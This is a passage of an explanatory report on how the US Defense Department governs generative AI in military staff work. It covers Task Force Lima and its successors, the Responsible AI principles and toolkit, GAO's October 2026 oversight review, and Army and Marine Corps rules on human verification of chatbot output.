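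Testing a recommendation is harder still, because there is no agreed answer to check it against. Experienced officers may disagree about the best way to hold a river line, and a staff cannot fight the same battle twice to compare plans. A leader can therefore gather fairly good evidence that a chatbot is suited to extracting tasks, but much weaker evidence that it is suited to choosing between plans. The full report may have distinguished among the hundreds of workflows in this way, but DoD has not published it.

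### Findings, recommendations and binding rules

The "well suited" condition appears among the task force's findings. Most of the recommendations that follow are about speed. The task force recommended continuing to run pilots, using commercial technology wherever it is good enough, and removing obstacles to expanding the best pilots. It also made some recommendations that address risk, including putting test teams in the pilots and providing plain-language guidance on what the tools can and cannot do.

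It also proposed eight next steps and named the CDAO to lead all of them, with other offices in support. That made one office responsible for speeding up security approvals, expanding access to tools and writing the guardrails.

The task force's findings and recommendations did not bind staff officers. A commander who used a chatbot for unsuitable work in December 2024 would have ignored its advice but not disobeyed an order from it. The table compares the findings and recommendations with the rules in force at the time.

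| Subject | Finding | Recommendation | Binding rule in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable uses | Leaders should deploy generative AI only where it is well suited | Write guidance on low-risk experiments | No general rule on suitability; separate documents restricted some uses |
| False output | Hallucination limits where DoD can use the technology | Put test teams in pilots and educate users | Users were accountable for results, but DoD only advised them to check |
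| Sensitive prompts | Generative AI has security weaknesses | Expand secure tools such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT; study classification by aggregation | No classified information or CUI in public chatbots |
| Security approval | The process is too slow for generative AI | Make ATOs faster and valid across DoD | Every system still needed an ATO |

### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

On 11 December 2024, Plumb closed the task force and announced its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. The cell belonged to the CDAO and worked with the Defense Innovation Unit, DoD's Silicon Valley office for buying commercial technology. Some of Lima's leaders moved to the cell and others to different CDAO projects. Plumb said the task force's recommendations were concrete enough to move to "actual execution", according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities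 cell*.

AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell* quotes Plumb's account of the cell's three-step process. The cell would first find promising tools and test them in quick experiments. It would then assess whether a tool worked, whether people used it and whether DoD could sustain it at a larger scale. If the results were good, DoD would buy the tool more widely. For staff advice, whether people use a tool is a weak test, since officers may like a chatbot that writes quickly and well even if its travel times are wrong.

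DoD planned to spend $100 million of research money from fiscal years 2024 and 2025:

- $35 million on four pilots with the most advanced commercial models
- $40 million on contracts with small businesses
- $20 million on computing and "sandboxes", which are closed environments for trying out software
- $5 million on quick experiments with users

Two of the pilots were for warfighting and two for enterprise management. The CDAO would run them in 90-day periods with other DoD organisations, including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field. Some of the work would take place in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of DoD exercises that test data and AI tools. DoD does not appear to have published the results, so it is hard to say whether any tool failed the second step.

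Plumb saw caution as compatible with speed. She told DefenseScoop that "better brakes make faster trains" and that DoD needed its own reliability standards, which would vary by use. A health record and an autonomous vehicle, for example, carry different security risks. Her view is a reasonable case for putting testers and developers in one team, because the testers see failures early, when they can still change the product. This arrangement works only if the team has enough testers and is willing to stop a project. None of the four budget headings was for testing alone, although Plumb said the pilots included test and evaluation.

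### Contracts with AI companies

The largest purchases came after Plumb left. On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. The total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

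These contracts fit the cell's purpose, but the announcement attributes them to the CDAO's own purchasing authority and does not mention the cell, so it is unclear how much the cell was involved. Three of the four companies now have models on GenAI.mil.

The contracts were for "agentic" workflows, in which software takes actions as well as writing text. A chatbot might draft a supply annex for an officer to check and send, while an agent could look up the battalions' fuel levels, fill in the annex and send it out. An officer who sees only the finished annex may not notice that the agent used last week's fuel figures. Task Force Lima's published findings do not cover agents separately, so they give no guidance on which of those steps a person should check.

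### Does the cell still exist?

DoD has not announced that it has closed the cell. The CDAO's web page still described it in the present tense sometime after September 2025, judging by its use of the abbreviation "DoW". But the CDAO itself has changed a great deal.

The CDAO moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025. Some analysts thought this could reduce attention to AI and create new bureaucratic barriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. But Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move sent "strong signals" that AI was a priority. By then the office was focusing on seven "pace-setting projects" from the January 2026 AI strategy, including GenAI.mil.

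In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and in November DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. DoD said existing programmes would continue and the mission was the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Trump's order does not change existing AI regulations, and earlier DoD policies still refer to the CDAO.

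Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website listed only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople did not give her an updated account of the office's structure. There is also no public sign of new money for the cell. Congress normally gives DoD two years to commit research funds, so the last of the original $100 million would have become unavailable for new contracts at the end of September 2026. The cell may still exist in name or as a small team, but its original work seems to have passed to other projects.

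### The GenAI.mil Task Force

The closest thing to a successor in the field is the GenAI.mil Task Force, which the CDAO announced in May 2026 as a 180-day pilot. Army Capt. Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Capt. Anthony McHugh lead it. The task force places technical experts in operational units to build AI into live missions and support battlefield decisions, according to *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026).

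By July the team had worked at Fort Bragg with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports DoD's statement that the aim there was to cut workflows from days to minutes. The team also won a software competition against 56 others. Neither the stated aim nor the competition win measures how often the new workflows produce mistakes. The pilot's 180 days, counted from the announcement, ended in mid-November, and DoD does not appear to have announced whether it extended the pilot.

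The new task force and the cell both come under the CDAO, but DoD has not described one as part of the other. The cell was supposed to test tools before DoD bought them widely, while the new task force helps units find uses for a platform that everyone already has. Lima had recommended experiments to understand the technology's limits "before enterprise-wide deployment". DoD did run some first, including NIPRGPT, but it opened GenAI.mil to its whole workforce five months before it announced the new task force to work out how operational units should use it.

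### Which recommendations DoD carried out

DoD followed most of Lima's recommendations on access. It funded pilots, signed contracts with leading AI companies, and gave staff a secure alternative to public chatbots on a far larger scale than NIPRGPT or CamoGPT. The CDAO also published a generative AI toolkit and guidance on guardrails.

DoD made slower progress on skills and on learning from experience. In December 2023, GAO found that DoD could not fully identify its AI workforce, and GAO's recommendations on the problem remain open. Task Force Lima also asked for a full strategy for buying and maintaining generative AI, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that DoD policy did not require officials to collect lessons from their AI purchases.

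The Responsible AI Working Council, which Hicks had chosen to receive Lima's lessons, stopped meeting in late 2024, at about the time the task force closed. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing GAO's October 2026 review, reports that the council did not meet again until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four DoD components told GAO that they had problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff, for instance, had trouble coordinating work under DoD's 2022 plan for Responsible AI. The council now meets again but has no charter.

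### Who is responsible for limits on use

On paper, according to GAO, the CDAO still writes guidance on Responsible AI and the components carry it out. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to assess, test and monitor systems, but its stated purpose was to speed up adoption. A separate policy branch planned to compare AI uses with existing policy and look for gaps.

In February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO also asked ten components about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched DoD's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the output, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*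 (2026) reports. These answers suggest that the components are not reliably making up for the office's lack of staff. However, ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and they included systems such as automatic target recognition as well as agents.

The scale of use makes central control harder. According to GAO, DoD had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026. Collins reports that by July, DoD personnel had built about 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, many of them to cope with extra work during the war with Iran. The two numbers are not directly comparable because an agent is often much smaller than a use case. But even a fully staffed division of ten could not judge whether each agent suited its task.

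Lima's condition depends on a leader choosing a situation and then deciding whether to deploy generative AI in it. That works for a tool with one purpose, such as checking fuel requests. With GenAI.mil, the Secretary decided once, for everybody, to deploy the tool, and each user now chooses the situation with every prompt. Unless a commander sets local limits, a major who asks the chatbot to rank three courses of action also decides that it is suited to that task.

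In October 2026, GAO recommended that the CDAO define the working council's roles and how often it meets, and address the shortage of Responsible AI staff. DoD agreed to both recommendations. These steps would help components share what they learn, but would not by themselves make anyone responsible for deciding which staff work suits a chatbot.

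## The Responsible AI principles and the generative AI toolkit

DoD's most general standard for deciding which staff work suits a chatbot is its set of five AI ethical principles. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them for the whole department on 21 February 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. DoD has since turned them into an implementation plan, a guidance memo and a toolkit of questions for project teams. Each document is more specific than the one before, and generally less binding.

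### The five principles

DoD's principles are that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None is specific to staff advice, so a staff has to work out how to apply them to a chatbot that drafts it.

Under the first principle, DoD personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. A staff officer cannot blame the chatbot for a wrong travel time in an estimate. But the principle does not specify who is responsible, which could be the captain who pasted in the figure, the operations officer who approved the estimate, or the officials who chose the model and put it on the network.

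Under the "equitable" principle, DoD must also take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The obvious cases are in personnel work, such as a chatbot that writes warmer performance reviews for men, but planning advice can be biased too. A model trained on far more text about American units than Estonian ones may rate a plan as risky just because an Estonian battalion holds a bridge. A staff can test for this by entering the same plan twice, changing only the battalion's nationality. It should repeat the test many times, because a chatbot's answers vary even when the input stays the same.

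A governable system does what its designers intended, and people can detect unintended effects and switch it off. Staff officers can easily stop using a chatbot and plan by hand, but finding the bad advice they have already used is harder. Suppose a supplier updates a model on Monday, and on Thursday an officer notices that the model's travel times have been too short since the update. The staff must then find every estimate they wrote with the model in those three days, which they can do only if someone recorded which documents the model was used for.

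DoDD 3000.09 applies the same five principles to autonomous weapons. The other two, traceability and reliability, are harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

### Can a staff trace a chatbot's advice?

Under the traceability principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. The methods, data sources and documentation should also be open to audit.

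The companies that supply GenAI.mil do not publish a full account of their models' training data, so a staff officer cannot audit that data. Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force respondent to GAO's survey of AI projects complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics.

How serious this is depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. On a lenient reading, a planner understands a chatbot well enough if they know which kinds of mistake it makes and how often. Officers similarly rely on weather forecasts without knowing the equations behind them, because they have long experience of how often the forecasts are wrong.

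DoD is stricter in at least one field, public affairs. Its instruction *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires press staff to identify the sources and characteristics of a model's training data, including its size, completeness and bias. They may need the vendor's help. They must also consider whether a tool whose training data is better understood would serve them better. A press officer probably could not do all this for any chatbot on GenAI.mil. The instruction applies only to public affairs, so it does not require this of a planner.

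A staff can still trace an individual answer, even if nobody outside the company can trace the model. It can save the prompt, the documents it supplied, the model's name and version, the output and the officer's changes. If the tool shows the source paragraph next to each travel time, an officer can check the figure in seconds. This works much less well for recommendations than for facts because, given the poor explainability that Task Force Lima noted, a complete log would include the chatbot's recommendation but not explain why the chatbot made it.

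### What counts as a "well-defined" use?

Under the reliability principle, DoD's AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and DoD will test the safety, security and effectiveness of each system within those uses throughout its life.

This suited most of the AI that DoD had in 2020. For example, the original Maven project, begun in 2017, finds and identifies objects in images and video. That use is explicit, so a tester knows what to measure. The tester can collect pictures with a known number of trucks, run the software and count how many it misses.

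With a general-purpose chatbot, the user decides the use while typing. Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, described loading papers into GenAI.mil and having it draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. That task is clear enough, but the same user could then ask the chatbot for a list of weaknesses in a defence plan, and the software would not mark the second request as a different use that needed its own test.

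DoD says ChatGPT Mil is for "unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration". That description includes most of what a headquarters does, so it doesn't show testers where to stop, as a definition should. DoD could argue that it already defines the use, but the principle would then require almost nothing.

A list of approved tasks would be more useful, but DoD has not published one. The testing might cost less than expected. Suppose DoD listed 50 common staff tasks and tested each of the three model families on GenAI.mil with 100 examples per task. That would produce 15,000 answers to mark, or 60,000 a year if each supplier updated its models four times a year and DoD retested them after each update. At ten minutes each, marking them would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time. This estimate covers only tasks with an answer to check, such as extracting deadlines,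 and leaves out the work of preparing the examples, but the cost is still small for a platform of this size.

A unit could instead define the use for each agent it builds on GenAI.mil. An agent that checks fuel requests, for example, has an explicit purpose, and its builder can test it. But most people who built the platform's roughly 100,000 agents presumably had no training in testing.

### The Implementation Pathway and its 64 lines of effort

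Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and set six tenets for putting them into practice. These cover governance, trust among the people who use AI in war, how DoD develops and buys AI, how it checks formal requirements, cooperation with allies, companies and universities, and the workforce. In June 2022 DoD published its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which divides the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigns each to an office.

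A line of effort is a piece of administrative work, such as writing guidance, training people or building a tool. The lines do not set out how a staff officer should use a chatbot. According to GAO, the components must find the money and people for their own lines. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first lines DoD completed was for components to appoint or hire Responsible AI leads.

As of April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines as unfinished, according to EconoTimes. DoD had therefore completed at most 35, or about 55%, in nearly four years. The count doesn't show whether those included the most important ones.

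The Pathway presents Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that people will use a system sooner if they have good reason to trust it. Johnson and Hanna (2024) made the same case in a slide presentation, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*. Matthew Johnson was then DoD's acting chief of Responsible AI and the main designer of its toolkit, and Michael Hanna was a naval intelligence officer. They wrote that Responsible AI gives troops and commanders assurance and so sustains the military's "tactical edge". The argument is sound for a tool that people distrust, but weaker for GenAI.mil, which spread quickly although many users had received little guidance. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy has since redefined Responsible AI to favour models without suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

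### The Guidelines and Guardrails memo

The CDAO applied the principles to chatbots in a memorandum of 12 July 2024, "Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence". DoD has not published the memo, but authorised DoD personnel can get a copy by writing to the CDAO's office. DoD does not appear to have published the accompanying technical report or announced its date.

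Other documents partly describe the memo. CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) describes it as guidance to help components identify and address risks as they buy, develop and deploy generative AI. The Marine Corps takes its list of the relevant technologies from the memo, including language models and several kinds of image generator.

The 2025 public affairs instruction requires press offices to comply with the memo and adds its own checklist. A press office may not proceed with a chatbot unless it has tested whether the tool works as expected for public affairs and has a plan for monitoring it. DoD has published no comparable department-wide condition for chatbots that help a headquarters choose a battle plan, so the public rules on testing are stricter for public affairs than for battle planning.

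This gap exists partly because DoD was slow to write a general instruction on AI. In an evaluation of how the CDAO governs AI, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2024) found that two central documents were still drafts in June 2024: the directive defining the CDAO's powers, which had been due two years earlier, and an instruction on AI policy for the whole department. Officials blamed the directive's delay on the amount of coordination it needed and a shortage of staff to publish it. Both the CDAO and the chief information officer's staff told the inspectors that the missing policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role.

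DoD issued the directive on 18 November 2024, four days after the Inspector General's report. It does not appear to have issued the instruction, which would have been the natural place to make the memo, or the toolkit that followed it, compulsory for everyone.

### How the toolkit works

The CDAO released the generative AI toolkit on 11 December 2024, the day it closed Task Force Lima. According to the launch notice, CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit turns the July memo into specific assessments for "GenAI project leaders". It shares its structure and much of its content with DoD's general Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023. The CDAO changed or added questions and included 33 more tools for risks specific to generative AI. Unlike the memo, the toolkit is public.

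A project team works through seven stages:

1. **Intake:** The team describes the problem, the intended users and the laws and policies that apply. It also considers whether generative AI is the right technology.
2. **Ideation:** The team decides what the system should do, consults the people it will affect and sets requirements.
3. **Assessment:** The team identifies risks and opportunities and examines the data it plans to use.
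4. **Development or acquisition:** The team builds or buys the system, with controls for the risks it has identified.
5. **Test and evaluation:** The team measures whether the system works and whether the controls do.
6. **Integration and deployment:** The team connects the system to the network and the staff's routine, trains the users and sets up monitoring.
7. **Use:** The team watches how the system performs, corrects it and eventually retires it.

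Three devices recur through these stages. One is the statement of concern, which CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes as a short factual statement that identifies a risk. For a planning tool, the team might write, "The tool may give a travel time that does not appear in the staff's estimates."

The team then takes each concern through six activities, whose initials spell SHIELD. It *sets foundations* by identifying the concern and the principles it involves, in this case reliability. It *hones operationalisations* by making the concern measurable, for example as the share of travel times that don't match the estimates. It *improves and innovates* by adding a control, perhaps a link from each figure to its source, and *evaluates status* by measuring the errors again. It *logs* the results *for traceability* and, once the staff is using the tool, *detects*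 new problems through continuous monitoring.

A responsibility flow sets out who is responsible for each part of the system and who takes over when something goes wrong. It fills a gap in the first ethical principle, which makes "DoD personnel" responsible without naming anyone. For example, a captain who finds a wrong travel time in the tool's output knows whom to call, and that person has the authority to suspend the tool.

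The third device, the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), lists social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks for the team to consider together. Engineers might otherwise consider only the technological ones. In the river example, a wrong travel time is a technological failure with an operational effect, because the reserve arrives late. If the reserve belongs to an ally, there may also be a political effect.

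Some software listed in the general toolkit comes from outside DoD. The CDAO does not endorse it, and a team still needs the normal approval before installing it on a DoD network. A team could therefore finish the paperwork for an assessment and then wait months for permission to run the test.

### Worked example: a tool that compares courses of action

Suppose a division headquarters wants a tool to compare three plans for holding a river line: a defence on the near bank, a defence in depth and a mobile defence built around a counterattack. The tool would read the plans and the staff's estimates, fill in a comparison table and recommend a plan. DoD is moving in this direction. Its Agent Network project aims to embed AI agents in command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

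The toolkit has a prescreening guide for teams to use before they start building. It covers suitability (whether generative AI fits the task), feasibility (whether the team can build and support the tool) and advisability (whether the team should do so, given the risks).

**Suitability.** The team can judge suitability more clearly if it divides "comparing courses of action" into smaller jobs. A language model is well suited to finding relevant facts in long estimates and drafting a list of each plan's strengths and weaknesses. It is a poor choice for calculating travel times, which route-planning software does more dependably, and unnecessary for adding up scores, which a spreadsheet does perfectly.

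The recommendation is the difficult part. In the earlier scoring for safety, speed and supply, the near bank got 1, 3 and 3, and the defence in depth got 3, 1 and 2. If safety has weight *w* and the other two each have weight 1, the near bank totals *w* + 6 and the defence in depth totals 3*w* + 3, so they tie at *w* = 1.5. The defence in depth wins if the commander gives safety more weight than that, and the near bank wins if the commander gives it less. A spreadsheet can show the commander that tipping point. If a chatbot only names a winner, its answer depends on a weight the commander didn't set. Generative AI therefore suits part of the job, but the team should drop the automatic recommendation.

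**Feasibility.** The team needs data, people, an approved model and time. It could test the tool on plans from 30 past exercises if someone kept them. Wartime plans would probably be Secret, so the team also needs an approved model on the Secret network. The toolkit's software may not be available there. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where a headquarters would do its most consequential planning.

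The tool must also save time when checking is included. Suppose the comparison takes three officers four hours by hand, or 12 officer-hours. With the tool, the draft is ready in minutes, but the officers spend nine officer-hours checking it against the estimates, so the saving is about three officer-hours. If they skip the checking, the saving appears to be nearly 12.

**Advisability.** The team weighs that saving against the harm a mistake could do. It might decide to build a narrower tool that extracts facts and drafts strengths and weaknesses, while officers score the plans and a spreadsheet adds up the scores. Or it might decide that saving three officer-hours is not worth the risk. Two careful teams could reach different answers because the assessment leaves the judgement to the people who carry it out, who in many cases also want the tool.

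If the team goes ahead, it writes statements of concern. Four examples are below, with a responsibility flow in the last column.

| Statement of concern | Test | Control | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool may give a figure that is not in the estimates | Check the figures from 30 past exercises by hand | Show the source paragraph next to each figure | The staff section that wrote the estimate |
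| The assessment may depend on which plan comes first | Enter the three plans in all six possible orders | Run several orders and show any disagreement | The project leader |
| The list of weaknesses may leave out an important one | Compare it with lists by experienced planners | Have officers write their own list first | The chief of plans |
| A supplier's update may change the results | Repeat the tests on the new version | Keep the old version until the new one passes | The project leader and whoever runs the platform |

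The first test shows why the team must choose its standard carefully. Suppose each of the 30 exercises contains 40 figures, 1,200 in all, and the tool gets 12 wrong, an error rate of 1%. If errors occur independently, about one new comparison in three would still contain at least one wrong figure (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). Whether that is acceptable depends on how often officers catch the errors and how serious the errors are, since a wrong load limit for a bridge matters more than a wrong paragraph number.

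The last row is difficult in practice if the division uses a model through a department-wide platform. The division probably cannot keep the old version running, because the platform's managers and the supplier decide when to change it. The responsibility flow then has to name someone outside the division, who may never have heard of the tool. A good assessment would identify this problem before the division depends on the tool.

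### Who has to use the toolkit

The toolkit is not binding by itself, but a component can require its use. The Inspector General's evaluation quotes the CDAO's description of the general Responsible AI Toolkit as "a voluntary process". The launch notice for the generative version describes it as a technical resource for a "federated approach", in which each component governs its own AI.

Two services have partly done this. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), issued in June, refers to testing and guardrails "in accordance with the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit". The U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has similar wording for developers and system owners. It also makes commands responsible for ensuring that developers, owners and users apply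 "appropriate risk assessment frameworks".

The Marine Corps gives three examples of such frameworks: the DoD toolkit, one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the Defense Innovation Unit. It does not make clear whether a command must use all three. The most natural reading is that a command must use something suitable, and that the toolkit would qualify. The guidance is also carelessly drafted, since the reference letter it gives for the toolkit belongs to the Implementation Pathway in its own list of references, perhaps because the drafters had borrowed the passage from elsewhere.

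Both services wrote their guidance before the generative toolkit came out, the Marine Corps by only a week, so they had the general version in mind. This probably makes little difference, because the two versions share a structure and the CDAO planned to merge the generative questions into the general toolkit's web application.

Even where a service requires an assessment, the duty falls mainly on the command and the project team, although the Marine Corps includes users among those who should apply a risk framework. A major who wants a paragraph shortened cannot reasonably go through seven stages first, and the toolkit's questions about development and acquisition would make no sense to them.

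As a result, staff face fewer checks when they do the same work more casually, even though casual use is more likely to go untested. If the division builds a tool to compare its three plans, its leaders should consider whether the tool is suitable, write down the risks and test the product. A major who pastes the three plans into GenAI.mil and asks which is best must still follow the rules on data and remains responsible for the result. But because there is no project, there is no intake stage, and nobody has to ask whether a chatbot suits the task. DoD does not appear to have published a toolkit assessment of GenAI.mil as a whole, which might have covered such uses in advance.

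Agents fall between the two. If a captain builds an agent in an afternoon and thirty colleagues start using it to compare plans, the captain is in effect a project leader. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* states that even small teams should go through all the steps and roles, although they can tailor the material to their programme. It accepts that one person may fill several roles. That is realistic, but it means the captain designs the agent, tests it and judges whether the test was good enough.

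### GAO's review of October 2026

A voluntary system depends on people who promote it, answer questions and notice when a project has skipped a step. In a report dated 14 October 2026 (GAO-27-107837), GAO examined whether DoD had such people.

GAO could not determine exactly how much AI DoD had to oversee. CDAO officials had reported 378 use cases but thought the true number was probably higher. Outsiders cannot check the list because Congress exempted DoD from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies must report. The CDAO said in its 2024 compliance statement that it was building an internal inventory.

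The ten Responsible AI positions date from a 2023 memo and include an AI ethicist. Oliverio reported that DoD had filled only three of them when GAO checked. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office restructured. If the three people in post had tried to review every known use case, each would have had 126. But under DoD's federated system the components are supposed to review use cases, so how well they do it matters more than the vacancies.

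GAO surveyed ten components, including Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. Only six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks for their projects, although this is among the first things the toolkit asks a team to do. The other four may have had low-risk projects or may not have looked for risks.

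The survey ran from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened, so the answers do not show how components oversee a chatbot that everyone can use. GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026.

The Responsible AI Working Council was supposed to connect the components. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force*, the 2023 memo that created Task Force Lima, Hicks directed that all DoD generative AI activities be coordinated through the council. But the council, the main forum for explaining the CDAO's generative AI toolkit, began a long pause in late 2024, at about the time the CDAO released the toolkit. GAO attributed the pause partly to a government-wide effort on AI risk.

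The pause hampered the Air Force, whose officials told GAO that they had struggled to get examples of good practice from other components while building their own governance system. GAO judged that without a charter, the council "is at risk of lapsing again."

DoD agreed by email to GAO's two recommendations, which concern a charter for the council and staffing of the Responsible AI Division. GAO lists both as open and has set no date for completing them.

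It also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. One of these, from GAO's 2023 review of the AI workforce, was that DoD set a timetable for defining and identifying the people who work on AI. DoD partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to finish labelling the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information.

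## What human review the rules require of staff advice

A staff officer does not need a project assessment to ask a chatbot a quick question, so the main check on most AI-drafted staff advice is the person who uses it. DoD's interim guidance of October 2023 made personnel accountable for what they did with a chatbot's output, but only advised them to verify it. The Army and the Marine Corps have since written their own rules, which hold the user responsible for mistakes but do not set out how to look for them.

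### The Marine Corps guidance

The U.S. Marine Corps issued NAVMC 5239.1, its guidance on generative AI, on 4 December 2024. It applies to the whole service and makes "system users" responsible for what they type into a chatbot, any output they accept, and the products and decisions they make with its help. Users are also responsible for labelling any document they created wholly or partly with a chatbot.

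The wording on checking is weaker, since users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". In military rules, "must" and "will" normally impose a duty, while "should" makes a recommendation. A Marine who skips the check has therefore not clearly broken the guidance, but is still responsible for any uncaught error.

The guidance does not define "accepted", "use" or "verify". It makes developers responsible for ensuring that users can accept or reject a system's output, which suits software with a button for accepting each suggestion. A chatbot usually has no such button, so pasting its text into a plan presumably counts as acceptance. If a captain pastes in a paragraph and a major then edits the plan around it, both may have accepted the paragraph.

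"Use" could begin when an officer puts a travel time into a draft, when the draft goes to another section, or when the commander sees it. Treating the earliest point as the start is safest, because other sections may rely on a wrong figure before anyone checks it.

The guidance also does not name a source to verify against. A planner could compare a chatbot's travel time with the engineers' estimate, recalculate it with route-planning software, or ask the same chatbot to confirm it. The last would be a poor check because the model could repeat its error, but the wording does not rule it out.

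The U.S. Marine Corps used firmer language in its January 2026 message on GenAI.mil, which made all personnel "responsible for critically evaluating and verifying any output" before official use. The message cites as its authority the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which announced NAVMC 5239.1. The message turned the original recommendation into a responsibility only for GenAI.mil, so Marines who use CamoGPT are still covered only by the recommendation.

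The 2026 message states a duty to check more clearly than the 2024 guidance does, which could matter if a prosecutor alleges dereliction. The weaker 2024 wording is not a complete defence, however, because a local order or the custom of the service can also create a duty.

Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy signed on 1 June, requires staff to verify all AI-generated content against institutional and service doctrine and policy. Staff must never treat AI as the "sole source" of truth for administrative decisions. The policy also prohibits students, faculty and staff from using AI-generated content to replace their own foundational analysis.

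That policy binds only the university and its parent command. Its standard would also be of limited help to someone planning a river crossing, because doctrine may show that a course of action lacks a reserve but not that a particular bridge is too weak for tanks.

### The Army guidance and the duty to keep records

The U.S. Army published its guidance on 27 June 2024, five months before the Marine Corps, and much of the wording is the same. Army users also "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". They "should label" documents made with generative AI, whereas Marines are responsible for labeling them.

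Army users are "not inherently responsible" for what a tool produces, but they have "sole responsibility" for accepting it and are accountable for the products and decisions that follow. If a chatbot invents a bridge and a planner puts it in the plan, for example, the planner is responsible for including it.

"Sole responsibility" fits awkwardly with how a headquarters works. A general who wants three plans by morning may leave a major no time to check them, yet the wording makes the major alone responsible for accepting them. The general remains responsible for the plan, because Army commanders answer for everything their units do or fail to do. The phrase is probably meant to stop users from blaming the tool or its developers.

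The Army guidance uses "must" about review in one place. Because chatbots can fabricate convincing data, a "robust review process" must accompany them, and this process "may include the critical thinking skills of human expertise". Taken literally, this makes review compulsory but human involvement optional. The sentence appears in the background section, apart from the users' duties, so it probably explains the risk rather than permitting users to leave the review to software.

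A year later, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) added record-keeping duties. System and application owners must capture prompts and outputs as potential records, decide which qualify as official records, and document their reasons. The public can request the official records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the Act exempts classified information and much of the internal advice that officials give before a decision.

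These records could help an investigator work out how a wrong travel time got into an order. They do not prevent the error, because the memo does not require anyone to check the output before using it. The memo requires the system's owner to capture prompts, so it does not require a planner who uses a department-wide platform to keep a separate copy.

### The Air Force, the Space Force and the Joint Staff

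The October 2023 guidance sets the minimum human review for airmen and Guardians. The Space Force's 2023 pause concerned tools and data and did not address checking a tool's output.

The Air Force has its own guidance, which may go further. According to NGAUS's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs*, the National Guard Bureau issued a memo on 20 July 2026 that supplements the Air Force's, the Army's and the department's guidance. The memo allows the bureau's public affairs staff to use AI and is meant to encourage experimentation while protecting accuracy and authenticity.

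The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has interim guidance on generative AI dated 27 September 2024. The reference list in the U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marines Corps Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (2025) describes the guidance as being about publicly available tools on government systems. That description does not seem to cover GenAI.mil, which is not open to the public.

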